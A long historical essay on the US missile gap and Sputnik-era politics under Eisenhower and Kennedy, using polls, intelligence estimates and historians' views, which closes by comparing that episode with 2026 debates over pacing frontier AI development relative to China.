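Dulles had a hard task because the administration had changed its account. In 1959 Neil McElroy, then defense secretary, had testified that the Soviet Union might soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. A week before Dulles appeared, McElroy's successor, Thomas Gates, told a House committee that there was no gap. He explained that the agencies now judged what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than what it could do. Johnson said his committees wanted to know "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed".

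Dulles answered that the agencies had more evidence as well as a new standard of measurement. He used a chart to show the senators that 15 of the 21 successful Soviet long-range tests had taken place in 1959. He described the programme as orderly and estimated the existing force at "a few, say ten". The committees' lawyer, Edwin Weisl, cross-examined him until 5.35 p.m. Symington accused the administration of manipulating the intelligence to mislead the public.

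Gates had described a better method, but the senators had reason to be wary of it. A government can change its intentions much faster than it can build factories, so a country that plans only for what an enemy intends may be caught unprepared. The change of method also looked convenient, because it produced more comforting estimates just as the budget was under attack. Evidence about launchers would have eased these concerns, but the CIA had almost none. Dulles was angry about the hearing and ordered a full review. Roland Inlow, one of his missile analysts, reported in February that nobody had yet identified any Soviet ICBM launch sites.

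An interagency working group then reviewed about 95 suspected missile sites. By April it had confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam and classed four others as possible. Inlow calculated that a large programme would have needed hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps 500,000, who would have been much harder to miss than a few launchers. Even so, the CIA's next forecast was for 400 missiles by mid-1963.

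### Why the denials failed

Eisenhower was right that there was no gap, but he could not prove it to his critics. He would not reveal the U-2 photographs, and Day points out in *Of myths and missiles* that air force generals could always claim the missiles were in territory the aircraft had not covered. The U-2 had never reached Plesetsk in northern Russia, where the Soviet Union was building its only operational base for the R-7. Eisenhower had also stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because Moscow protested and he hoped for an arms agreement. Plesetsk was one of the main targets of Powers's flight in May 1960, but he never reached it.

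The armed services also had money at stake. If the Soviet Union had hundreds of ICBMs, the air force needed more missiles to hit them and more bombers to replace those it would lose in a surprise attack. If the Soviet Union had only a few, the army and navy could claim a larger share of the budget. Each service's forecast matched its interest, so other officials found it easy to dismiss the low army and navy figures, which turned out to be the most accurate. Kaplan describes briefings at the Strategic Air Command in which intelligence officers claimed that the Russians had hidden missiles in barns and medieval monasteries. The officers may well have believed this. Democrats in Congress heard mainly the air force's figures and did not know how much the agencies disagreed.

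Khrushchev's boasts gave the air force and other Americans who wanted more missiles their best evidence. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and he bragged that its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". CIA analysts who studied such statements that June accepted the mass production as fact. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts that Khrushchev's son asked him why he was exaggerating, and Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles was less important than getting the Americans to believe in Soviet power. The exaggeration worked well for about two years and cost him far less than a real missile force.

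Some of Eisenhower's critics had a better argument than Symington's. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, worried, like the Gaither panel, about how much of the American force would survive a surprise attack. He wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959 that comparing the two countries' stocks of missiles did not address this problem. Even a small number of Soviet missiles might destroy unprotected bombers, so Eisenhower's defenders could not answer him just by showing that Symington's numbers were too high.

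The danger still depended on the size of the Soviet force, and RAND knew less about that than it supposed. Its analysts tested their conclusions by assuming attacks with as few as 150 missiles, a number they considered cautious. After 1958 the CIA no longer sent the national estimates to contractors, so RAND relied on figures from the air force, which paid for its work. Most of its analysts did not know that the army and navy expected only about 50 Soviet missiles in mid-1961.

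### What Kennedy had been told

Kennedy raised the missile gap throughout the 1960 campaign, but he often worded the charge carefully. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a discussion among historians, quotes him as wishing to avoid "the conflicting claims and confusions over dates and numbers", which he called largely differences of degree. This wording let him back away from the charge if the numbers fell, but it also described the estimates fairly.

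In July 1960 Eisenhower arranged for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Strategic Air Command and Allen Dulles to brief Kennedy and Johnson in secret. By Dulles's account, Kennedy asked him how the country stood in the missile race, and he replied that this was a question for the Defense Department. Kennedy kept making the missile gap charge afterwards.

Historians disagree about how badly this reflects on Kennedy. Some argue that he had learned the truth and ignored it because the issue was too useful to give up. Christopher Preble, who wrote a book on Kennedy and the missile gap, argues that he exploited a myth as a candidate and kept it going as president to justify a military build-up. Kennedy's defenders say that he did not have access to the intelligence, but Day mentions this claim only as an allegation.

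The poor quality of the intelligence bears on both views. By the CIA paper's own account, the forecast of 140 to 200 Soviet launchers for mid-1961 was "substantially unchanged" at the time of the election. The agencies' new estimate of 1 August 1960 contained 36 dissenting footnotes. For mid-1963, Dulles preferred a forecast of 400 missiles, the air force 700, and the army and navy 200. The first Corona film came back later in August but did not settle the question, and no satellite photographed an ICBM site until December.

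An honest briefer that summer would therefore have told Kennedy that the Soviet Union probably had about ten ICBMs, and that most of the agencies expected it to pull ahead in 1961 but disagreed about how far. Nobody could have used the agencies' estimates to assure him that the gap did not exist. He did have grounds for presenting it as a disputed forecast, and his more careful speeches came close to that.

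### The gap disappears

McNamara became defense secretary in January 1961. He and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, who had firmly believed in the gap, went through the satellite photographs and found no sign of large numbers of Soviet launchers. On 6 February McNamara told Pentagon reporters that there was no missile gap, or that any gap favoured the United States. He thought he was speaking in confidence, but the reporters rushed out to file the story. Two days later Kennedy told a press conference that his officials were still studying the question and that it was too early to judge.

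McNamara was ahead of his own government's estimates. On 14 February Sherman Kent, whose CIA office drafted the NIEs, dictated a note for Dulles to use in briefing Congress. Kent said the analysts knew the missile itself fairly well, but had such weak evidence about production and deployment that they would rather have given no numbers. They gave them only because the weapon was so dangerous. "The unpleasant fact", he said, was that they did not know precisely how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. In June the majority still put the number at 50 to 100.

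Better evidence arrived over the spring and summer. In May the CIA received a report from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain. He called the missile gap a hoax and said the Soviet ICBM programme was practically nonexistent, though he warned that the country would eventually have many missiles. Soviet test flights showed that a new, smaller ICBM was coming, which explained why so few R-7s had appeared. The new missile had run into serious trouble during development, and in October 1960 one had exploded at Tyuratam, killing Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, and many others. In June and July 1961 Corona satellites photographed two new missile complexes, both still under construction.

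The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the revised estimate of 21 September, which put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The analysts could now base their forecasts on building sites they had seen. Each complex seemed to have eight launchers and to take 18 months to two years to build. Their high forecast for mid-1963 included 96 launchers from eight complexes already under construction and four more to come, plus the 25 launchers that might already exist. Their low forecast included 64 launchers from six complexes under construction and two more to come, plus 10 existing launchers. They rounded the totals of 74 and 121 to a range of 75 to 125. The actual number in mid-1963 was 91.

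Air force intelligence still dissented, insisting that the Soviets had about 50 launchers. Alsop, who had done as much as any journalist to spread the alarm, obtained the new estimate and published its main finding four days after the agencies issued it.

Kennedy then had Gilpatric make the American lead public. In a speech to businessmen at Hot Springs, Virginia, on 21 October 1961, Gilpatric said that even after a Soviet surprise attack the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union had used. Khrushchev, who was pressing the Western powers to give up their position in Berlin, learned from the speech that Washington no longer believed his boasts. Eisenhower had kept quiet because of the risk that Moscow would respond by building more weapons. Kennedy accepted that risk, and he now had satellite photographs of the missile sites to rely on.

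### The build-up that went ahead anyway

The new administration was already buying more weapons. Preble reports that two supplementary requests in 1961 raised the defence budget by more than 15 per cent. Kennedy sent Congress the first in March, seven weeks after McNamara's remark to the reporters, and the second in July, during the Berlin crisis. The United States later deployed 1,000 solid-fuel Minuteman missiles, which were kept in underground silos and could launch within minutes.

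Preble blames the myth for this build-up, but Kennedy's officials had other reasons too. The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* notes that many Americans also doubted that Eisenhower's policies could stop communism outside Europe, and wanted new ones. Wohlstetter's argument also still held. Missiles in silos and submarines were more likely to survive a surprise attack than bombers on runways, and Eisenhower himself had started the Minuteman and Polaris submarine programmes. Survivability was a good reason to replace exposed weapons with protected ones, but a much weaker reason to build 1,000 Minutemen when the Soviet Union had fewer than 100 ICBM launchers in mid-1963. Penkovsky had warned, however, that many more would come.

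In the spring of 1963 Kennedy asked McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, for a history of how the missile gap had come about. Johnson, by then president, was franker in 1967, when he told an audience that satellite photographs showed that American guesses about Soviet missiles had been far off. Because of those guesses, he said, "We were building things we didn't need to build."

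## What restraint cost at home, and how historians judge it

Polls suggest that the Soviet satellites did little to hurt Eisenhower with the public, and that most of his trouble was in Washington. For three years Democrats and newspaper editors told Americans that he had let the country fall behind in space. He also could not disprove the missile gap while he was in office, and even a false accusation can lose a president votes. Many later writers have assumed that he suffered serious political damage.

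### Approval before and after Sputnik

Every few weeks, Gallup asked people whether they approved of the way Eisenhower was "handling his job as President" (wording from The American Presidency Project's *Presidential Job Approval*). The question covered everything he did, so the answers are a fair measure of his overall standing but show little about why people approved or disapproved.

Gallup's *Presidential Approval Ratings* puts Eisenhower's approval at 79 per cent in December 1956, just after his re-election, and at 59 per cent in the last poll before Sputnik, which ended on 24 September 1957. During that 20-point fall, he quarrelled with Congress over a record peacetime budget, which many in his own party thought too large, and a recession began in August. The first poll after the launch put his approval at 57 per cent. Between the two polls he had also sent paratroopers to Little Rock,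 Arkansas, to protect black students entering a white high school. The two-point fall is too small to distinguish from sampling error, and even if it was real, it cannot be attributed to Sputnik alone.

Some accounts make the damage look worse than it was. *American Heritage* puts Eisenhower's approval at 50 per cent in late 1957, but Gallup's series has no reading below 57 that year. *Eisenhower for Our Time* compares 79 per cent in January with 57 in November. It says that Little Rock and the economy contributed, but the two figures don't show that nearly all of the fall came before October.

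Eisenhower's approval stood at 60 per cent in the first week of January 1958, after Americans had read about a second Sputnik, the Gaither report, the president's stroke and the Vanguard explosion. It fell to 48 per cent, the lowest of his presidency, at the end of March. By then three American satellites had reached orbit, one of them the day before the poll's interviews began. The recession is a much likelier cause of the drop than setbacks in space. Unemployment rose from about 4 per cent in August 1957 to 7.5 per cent the following July, although the timing doesn't match exactly, because Eisenhower's approval was already recovering by the summer.

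Gallup's figures around other events in space show the same thing:

| Event | President | Last poll before, % | First poll after, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik 1, October 1957 | Eisenhower | 59 | 57 |
| Sputnik 2, November 1957 | Eisenhower | 57 | 58 |
| Vanguard explosion, December 1957 | Eisenhower | 58 | 60 |
| Explorer 1, January 1958 | Eisenhower | 58 | 54 |
| Soviet probe hits the Moon, September 1959 | Eisenhower | 67 | 66 |
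| Gagarin's flight, April 1961 | Kennedy | 78 | 83 |
| Kennedy's Moon speech, May 1961 | Kennedy | 75 | 74 |
| First Moon landing, July 1969 | Nixon | 58 | 65 |

No Soviet first lowered a president's approval by more than two points. Kennedy's rose after Gagarin's flight and the Bay of Pigs, probably because Americans rallied to him in a crisis. The largest gain followed the Moon landing, but Nixon lost it within two months. Single readings are weak evidence, since Eisenhower's approval went from 57 to 49 to 63 percent in about a month in the summer of 1960. The table also cannot show how popular he would have been if the United States had launched the first satellite.

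### How frightened were Americans?

In October 1958 Donald Michael, a social psychologist, reviewed the polls on Sputnik for a seminar in Washington. He began with two newspapers, according to International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958). The *New York Times* had given the launch a headline three rows deep, while the *Milwaukee Sentinel* ran a short article on page three. Michael thought most Americans were closer to Milwaukee. (The city had a distraction, as The Space Review's *Eisenhower’s Sputnik Moment* points out, because its baseball team was playing in the World Series.)

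The Opinion Research Corporation found that 13 per cent of Americans thought the country had fallen dangerously behind. Another 36 per cent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 per cent thought it was at least level. In a Gallup poll in Washington and Chicago, only half saw Sputnik as a blow to American prestige, and 60 per cent expected the United States to make the next great advance. Michael concluded that if anyone had suffered a trauma, it was the people in Washington. They had judged the public's mood from newspapers that exaggerated it.

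The pollster Claude Robinson came to a similar view. *Eisenhower for Our Time* describes the survey he made just after Sputnik and extended after Explorer 1. Nearly everybody had heard of Sputnik, but 40 per cent had dismissed it without serious thought. When Robinson asked why the country was behind in missiles, 69 per cent blamed science teaching, 63 per cent blamed rivalry between the armed services and 39 per cent blamed the president's leadership. More than half of those who blamed the president's leadership were Democrats. Robinson's survey is probably not independent of the one Michael quoted, because he had founded the Opinion Research Corporation. Nor was he disinterested, since he went on to poll for Nixon in 1960.

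Part of the public's calm came from not knowing much about satellites. In Baltimore only about 17 per cent of people had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and newspaper explanations hardly changed that. In Minnesota 65 per cent believed the United States could put one up within 30 days of the Russians, but it took almost four months.

People worried more about missiles. Gallup soon found that half of Americans thought the Soviet Union was ahead in them, and American Heritage reports that by early 1958 more than a third believed Soviet missiles could wipe out most American cities within hours. One in three expected a world war by the early 1960s. *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears* describes anxiety about both what advanced rockets could do on earth and the unknown uses of satellites. Someone could be unconcerned about Sputnik but afraid of the rocket that launched it, so these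 answers are compatible with Michael's. But Americans had feared nuclear war before Sputnik, and without answers to the same questions from early 1957, it is impossible to say how much the satellite added to that fear.

Two historians have since agreed with Michael. Yanek Mieczkowski argues in *Eisenhower's Sputnik Moment* (2013) that the great majority of Americans did not panic, and that "elite voices" in politics and the press created the crisis. Roger Launius told *Scientific American* that people were not "running around with their hair on fire". He also said that reporters asked Eisenhower a couple of questions about Sputnik and then moved on to Little Rock, but they pressed him harder than that on 9 October.

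Americans did become gloomier about the competition. In December 1959, according to the Marist Poll, Gallup found that 44 per cent expected the Russians to reach the Moon first and 35 per cent the Americans. Only 34 per cent thought the United States was ahead in long-range missiles. That month Eisenhower's approval was 67 per cent in one poll and 77 per cent in the next. Evidently many people believed the country was behind and did not hold it against him.

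It is harder to know whether Americans would have paid to catch up. In Robinson's survey, 41 per cent thought Congress had been too careful with money. The evidence is better for the years after Eisenhower left office. In *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, Launius (2003) collected 1960s polls on whether the government should pay to send astronauts to the Moon, and found a majority in favour only once, in October 1965. There was no majority in June 1961, a few weeks after Kennedy's speech. Throughout the decade, between 45 and 60 per cent said the government was spending too much on space. Launius warns that answers about money depend heavily on the wording, and a Moon landing cost far more than anything proposed in 1957. People might also have answered differently about missiles. Still, it is hard to find evidence in these polls that Eisenhower was defying a popular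 demand for a space race.

### The congressional elections of 1958

On 4 November 1958 the Republicans lost 48 seats in the House and 13 in the Senate. The Senate loss was among the largest any party has suffered in one election.

The president's party nearly always loses seats in midterm elections, and in 1958 the Republicans had other problems. Many of their senators had won in 1952 with Eisenhower at the top of the ballot and now had to run without him. Unemployment had peaked that summer. In Ohio, California and several other states, ballot measures to ban compulsory union membership brought out union members, who also voted against the Republicans backing the measures. Sherman Adams, the aide who had joked about outer-space basketball, resigned in September after the public learned that he had accepted gifts from a businessman. Little Rock probably mattered less, at least in the congressional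 races, because the Republicans had hardly any southern seats to lose.

Democrats used Sputnik against Republicans, some of whom may have lost their seats because of it. But its effect on Eisenhower's approval rating is hard to detect. In mid-October 1958 his approval was 57 per cent, the same as a year earlier, in the week after the launch.

The Republican defeat in the 1958 midterm elections, whatever its cause, made restraint harder. Eisenhower spent his last two years facing much larger Democratic majorities, and several of his critics in Congress were preparing to run for president. He still balanced the budget for 1960.

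### Space in the 1960 campaign

Lyndon Johnson had quickly seen that space could help him politically. Mieczkowski thinks he wanted an issue to use against the Republicans, who had the advantage on most others. He was also competing with Stuart Symington for the Democratic nomination. Symington had asked for the full Armed Services Committee to investigate the missile programme, but Johnson arranged for his own subcommittee to do it. Symington blamed Eisenhower, while the Republicans blamed Harry Truman, the previous president. Johnson hoped to look presidential while both sides looked partisan.

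Kennedy, who won the nomination instead, had shown little interest in space, but the issue suited a campaign about national decline. History News Network's *What Would Eisenhower Think of the U.S.-China Space Rivalry?* reports that he told voters the country was "second in space" and that its standing in the world had slipped. He said he had based his campaign on the belief that Americans were uneasy about a "drift in our vitality and prestige". Space was an easily understood example of this rather vague complaint, and Kennedy used it alongside the missile gap and the leaked polls of foreign opinion.

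In 1960 a reporter asked Eisenhower why he did not speed up the space programme "in view of the international prestige at stake". Eisenhower made him repeat the question, then denied that American prestige was in danger. He called the Soviet flights spectacular but said that Americans had no need to "bow our heads in shame".

Nixon had to defend this record, although he had privately thought it inadequate since 1957 and had wanted a bolder space programme to run on. He could not attack a president whose popularity he needed, and he could not cite the secret photographs. In July 1960, to win over Nelson Rockefeller, he agreed to a joint statement that there must be "no price ceiling" on American security, which Eisenhower took as a rebuke. While arguing with Khrushchev in a model kitchen at a Moscow exhibition in 1959, Nixon had said that the Soviet Union might be ahead in rocket thrust but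 the United States was ahead in colour television. Kennedy reminded Nixon of this in their last televised debate and said he himself thought rocket thrust was more important.

Eisenhower made things worse in August. When a reporter asked for an example of a major idea of Nixon's that he had adopted, he answered, "If you give me a week, I might think of one." The Democrats made good use of the remark. Shanahan (2014), in *Eisenhower's Parallel Track*, treats it as a slip by a president who wanted to make clear that the final decisions were his.

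Some of Kennedy's own advisers disliked the way he was campaigning. Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer who sat on Eisenhower's science committee, was also helping the Democrats. Shanahan recounts that in September Wiesner telephoned George Kistiakowsky, the president's science adviser, to say that he was "more and more alarmed by some of the things Kennedy is saying". Wiesner blamed the influence of Symington and others, and wondered how the White House would react if he joined Kennedy's party for a while.

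Kennedy won by about 113,000 votes out of nearly 69 million, or less than 0.2 per cent. A switch of fewer than 28,000 votes from Kennedy to Nixon in Illinois and Texas would have made Nixon president.

Space could easily have moved that many people. So could a new recession, the first television debate, Kennedy's Catholicism (which both won and lost him votes), his call to Martin Luther King's wife while King was in jail, or Johnson's place on the ticket in Texas. In a result this close, anything that shifted a few voters was decisive, so calling an issue decisive explains very little. A stronger claim would need evidence that people who would otherwise have chosen Nixon turned against him over space or missiles, and that they outnumbered those who preferred him on defence.

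The election result was not a clear verdict on Eisenhower either. In late October, Gallup found that 58 per cent of Americans approved of him, while Nixon won just under half of the vote. Gallup's sample included people who did not vote, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but many people who approved of the president must have voted for Kennedy.

### Where the historians disagree

The first historians of Eisenhower's presidency mostly thought him passive, and Shanahan complains that some textbooks still do. On the main question, opinion has since moved a long way in his favour. Stephen Ambrose called his calm after Sputnik "one of his finest hours" and thought it had saved the United States countless billions of dollars, and James Patterson largely agrees. Both knew, as Eisenhower's critics had not, that there was no missile gap and that American nuclear strength was growing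 quickly.

Robert Divine argues in *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993) that events "fully justified" Eisenhower's refusal to take hasty measures, but that he failed a crucial test of leadership because he did not convince Americans that all was well. Divine cites the uproar in Congress and the press as evidence. Mieczkowski replies that the public was never as frightened as the politicians said, and that historians have underrated Eisenhower's leadership. But he agrees that the administration handled publicity poorly, calling it the "least media-savvy" since Herbert Hoover's.

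The polls support Mieczkowski about the public, but they do not refute Divine's complaint, because a president also has to persuade Congress. Eisenhower did not, and had to accept extra defence spending as a result. He also kept the Dyna-Soar, a winged bomber that the air force wanted to fly at the edge of space. According to the review of *The Other Space Race*, Nicholas Sambaluk shows that Eisenhower thought it expensive, impractical and dangerous, but was reluctant to cut it while the air force was so popular. The project ran until 1963 without a flight and, by Shanahan's figure, cost more than $660 million, about six times the approved budget for Vanguard.

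Walter McDougall's *...the Heavens and the Earth* (1985) focuses more on what Eisenhower left behind than on his speeches. It describes Sputnik as the start of an American technocracy, a state that plans and funds technical change for its own purposes. Eisenhower tried to prevent this and warned in his farewell address that a "scientific-technological elite" might capture public policy. But he also signed the laws that created NASA and funded science teaching, and his successors used them on a scale he would not have allowed. McDougall's case depends on how these institutions grew, and the growth of NASA's budget under Eisenhower himself is good evidence for it. It is less clear that Eisenhower could have stopped this by withholding his support, since Congress was ready to set up a space agency without him.

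Historians also dispute how far the policy was his own. Fred Greenstein argued in 1982 that Eisenhower cultivated a passive image to hide how closely he controlled affairs. "The Reluctant Racer", which Greenstein later wrote with David Callahan for a 1993 symposium, presents a president drawn into a competition he would have preferred to avoid, as its title suggests. Sambaluk and Shanahan see the policy as more deliberate. Sambaluk stresses that by 1955 the administration had thought carefully about space and made freedom of space an aim. Shanahan goes further and argues that Sputnik had no effect on Eisenhower's policies, which ran on a "parallel track" to the clamour in Washington.

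Shanahan is convincing about the secret half of the programme, which began before Sputnik and had nothing to do with prestige, but much less so about the public half. Eisenhower asked for an army rocket as a backup only after Sputnik, and he accepted a civilian agency only after Killian's scientists had talked him into it, as Shanahan himself says. Callahan and Greenstein's phrase fits Eisenhower's handling of Project Mercury, which he gave top priority without much enthusiasm, and Shanahan's fits his decision to start Corona.

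The essay in History News Network makes a different criticism, that Eisenhower was too cold to understand prestige, which depends on feelings such as pride. It quotes Nixon, who called him the "most unemotional and analytical man in the world". Eisenhower certainly misjudged how his calm would look. But he had wanted the prestige of a satellite himself in May 1957, so he understood its appeal well enough, even though he doubted that it was worth much money.

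### What allowed him to hold out

Eisenhower had commanded the Allied armies in Western Europe in the Second World War, so few politicians could tell him that he did not understand defence. Even a reporter pressing him about Sputnik began by mentioning Americans' "great faith" in his military knowledge. Pew Research Center's *Partisan gap in presidential approval is wider now than in past decades* shows that an average of 50 to 57 per cent of Democrats also approved of him in each of his first three years. He could therefore lose a good deal of support without becoming unpopular. Nixon made much the same case for the administration in 1960 but had no such reputation to draw on.

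Eisenhower also did not have to face the voters again, because the Twenty-second Amendment, ratified in 1951, made him the first president constitutionally barred from a third term. This left him free to be unpopular, but Republican candidates had to live with the political consequences of his restraint and so had good reason to drop his policy once he left office, or even before. Nixon and Rockefeller both asked for more than he was willing to spend.

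Secret knowledge from the U-2 also reassured Eisenhower. *Eisenhower for Our Time* recounts that Allen Dulles advised him to tell the public about the photography. He refused, and the month after Sputnik he wrote to an old friend, Swede Hazlett, about things he could not mention that "would do much to allay the fears of our own people". Sambaluk calls his secretive methods "as much of a trap as a tool", because they left the public argument to his opponents. The photographs also helped him only with missiles, not with deciding whether a flight to the Moon was worth the cost.

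Eisenhower relied on his science advisers on space. Killian chose them partly because they shared the president's general outlook, and he kept out enthusiasts such as the physicist Edward Teller and Wernher von Braun. The White House did not publish the names of special panel members, which protected them from lobbying by the services and manufacturers. About half of the main committee were Democrats, but Shanahan concedes that on space its members tended to reach conclusions that suited Eisenhower's principles. Eisenhower may therefore have heard too little from people who disagreed with him. When Killian visited him shortly before his death in 1969, Eisenhower asked after "my scientists" and said that they were one of the few groups in Washington who had come to help the country and not themselves.

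Kennedy got similar advice from some of the same men. Edwin Land, Edward Purcell and Donald Hornig, who had all worked for Eisenhower, contributed to Wiesner's report to Kennedy of 10 January 1961. They thought the United States was very unlikely to put the first man into orbit. Like Eisenhower's advisers a month earlier, they found that science alone did not justify hurrying, and warned that a crash programme might set back later human flights by taking people, rockets and money from them. Kennedy made Wiesner his science adviser, and four months later he asked Congress to support landing a man on the Moon.

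## The comparison with restraint in artificial intelligence

In the autumn of 2026 Americans were arguing about artificial intelligence (AI) much as Eisenhower's critics had argued about space, with China in place of the Soviet Union. Some wanted *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced systems. Others objected that China would use the time to overtake the United States. On 6 October Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, likened this objection to the missile scare and argued that it "misreads Beijing's capabilities".

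*Foreign Policy* published an article on the same theme that month, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval summarised in Russian. Its author sees similar reasoning in the air force's forecast of 500 Soviet ICBMs by 1960 and the belief that China will be first to human-level AI unless American companies redouble their efforts. The author still considers China a serious competitor, but objects that Americans compare models' test scores while Beijing judges success by how widely factories, offices and foreign developers use AI. Chinese firms installed 354,000 industrial robots last year, more than the rest of the world combined. In mid-September, seven of the nine most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. Brookings also describes Chinese policy as aiming for wide use of AI across the economy rather than human-level AI.

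The missile gap was a forecast of a Soviet lead that never came. The fear about AI is different, because most people on both sides of the debate accept that American models are better now and disagree about what would happen if American companies slowed down. The two cases are more alike in how people reach their conclusions. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, goes through the usual reasons for thinking that China is about to win. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and the scarce input for AI is advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, despite the belief that such researchers are going home.

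Qian thinks that Americans mistake China's resources for capabilities and its ambitions for achievements. American analysts made both mistakes about Soviet missiles by estimating output from factory floor space and believing Khrushchev's boast of mass production. The *Foreign Policy* article runs some risk of the second mistake by citing a Chinese plan for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 per cent "penetration" by 2027, though it admits that nobody is quite sure what the figure measures.

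### DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and Sputnik

People who wanted the United States to hurry had already compared Chinese AI to Sputnik. In January 2025 a little-known Chinese company, DeepSeek, released a model that rivalled the best American ones and claimed to have trained it for $6 million. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the investor Marc Andreessen called the release AI's Sputnik moment. Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

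The next shock came on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the model beat the newest ones from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). In a broader ranking of text, it finished ahead of the model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40 per cent less. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told his colleague Michael Froman in an interview that Moonshot claimed Kimi was comparable to the best American models. A Brookings commentary two weeks after the release concluded that the gap was "much smaller than people had thought".

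The Axios headline claimed a good deal more than those two results could support, much as people in 1957 judged all of Soviet technology by one satellite. Americans then could not examine the rocket. Moonshot, by contrast, published Kimi's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) eleven days after the release, so anyone with enough computing power could run the model and test the company's claims.

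### The companies ask to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Later that month he told the United Nations Security Council that mismanaged AI "could pose a risk to all of humanity", and Sam Altman of OpenAI joined him in asking for international cooperation and political oversight. Common Dreams' *When AI Takes Control of Weapons Systems*, an opinion piece hostile to President Trump, contrasts their warnings with his response. Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a president with a high IQ. He agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to set up a communication channel and a dialogue on AI. But he opposed regulation, and the companies signed only a voluntary commitment that nobody can enforce.

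In 1957 senators, generals and arms manufacturers urged haste, and Eisenhower held back. The roles were reversed in 2026, when some of the people building artificial intelligence asked for a slower pace and the president refused.

Amodei is not much like Eisenhower, because he accepts that there is a race and wants to use part of the American lead to make AI safer. He wrote that pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", and that democracies should keep that lead as large as possible. In his view, how far the United States can slow down depends on China's progress.

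Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and he asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. From the policies they favoured, she inferred that they thought "the larger, the better". A government that reasons this way will never consider its lead large enough to give up some of it.

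### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research group, tracks AI models' release dates and scores on many tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from Epoch's figure for the gap between American and Chinese models. Speakers on a panel recorded in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* assumed a similar gap. Two articles on the national security site The Cipher Brief give lower figures.

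| Source of the estimate | Months by which Chinese models trail American ones |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, as ChinaTalk reports it | About 7 on average |
| 80,000 Hours | 6.5 |
| David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, in 80,000 Hours | 6–9 |
| Panel at Stanford FSI | 6–9 |
| The Cipher Brief, on open-source Chinese models | 3–6 |
| The Cipher Brief, on the most advanced models | 2–3 |

These estimates differ by about half a year at most, and all of them put the United States ahead. The official forecasts of Soviet missiles in 1960 differed much more, and the public could not check any of them.

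Epoch dates models by their public release. This is a weakness, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would therefore add two months to the American lead. Outsiders cannot test unreleased models, so a Chinese laboratory could in principle be hiding a better one, but it would still have to train that model on far fewer chips than its American rivals have.

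China is surprisingly close behind, given its shortage of chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how models have improved with computing power in the past, that advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks Chinese companies recover half of this through *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. That leaves six and a half months, close to the measured gap, although there is little evidence about distillation.

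### If American companies slowed down

ChinaTalk concludes from these figures that the United States could slow down without an agreement with China and probably keep its lead. Chinese companies save effort by following American ones. They copy answers from American models, learn which methods work, and buy training materials once the price has dropped. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies lose some of that help.

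Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, each is worth about three months. If the American government limited its companies to half their computing power, they would lose about three months of their lead. If it limited them to a quarter, they would lose six and a half months, nearly all of it. The actual loss might be smaller, since Chinese companies would also have less to copy. By this rough arithmetic, the country could accept a moderate limit but not a severe one.

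ChinaTalk also considers a rule requiring American companies to test new models for longer before release. This would not be pacing, because the companies could keep improving their models in private. Chinese companies would have to wait longer for new models to copy, so the real gap might stay the same or even widen.

It is uncertain how much help China would lose if America slowed down. Anthropic claims that new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the safeguards work, Chinese companies will fall further behind even without an American slowdown, and a slowdown will take less help away from them.

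A bigger doubt is whether past trends will continue. AI systems increasingly write the software used in AI research, and one of the proposed limits on American companies would restrict this. If Chinese companies faced no such limit and their systems began to improve themselves quickly, the old relation between computing power and months would no longer be a reliable guide. But those companies would need good enough models and enough chips to run them, so their chip shortage would still hold them back.

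### What being ahead is worth

Eisenhower refused to spend much on space spectaculars because most of their value lay in coming first, but he spent billions on missiles. His example therefore supports pacing only if a lead in AI is worth little more than prestige. Some of the competition is about prestige, such as the contest for first place in model rankings. But AI also writes software and runs factory equipment, which benefits a country whatever its rank.

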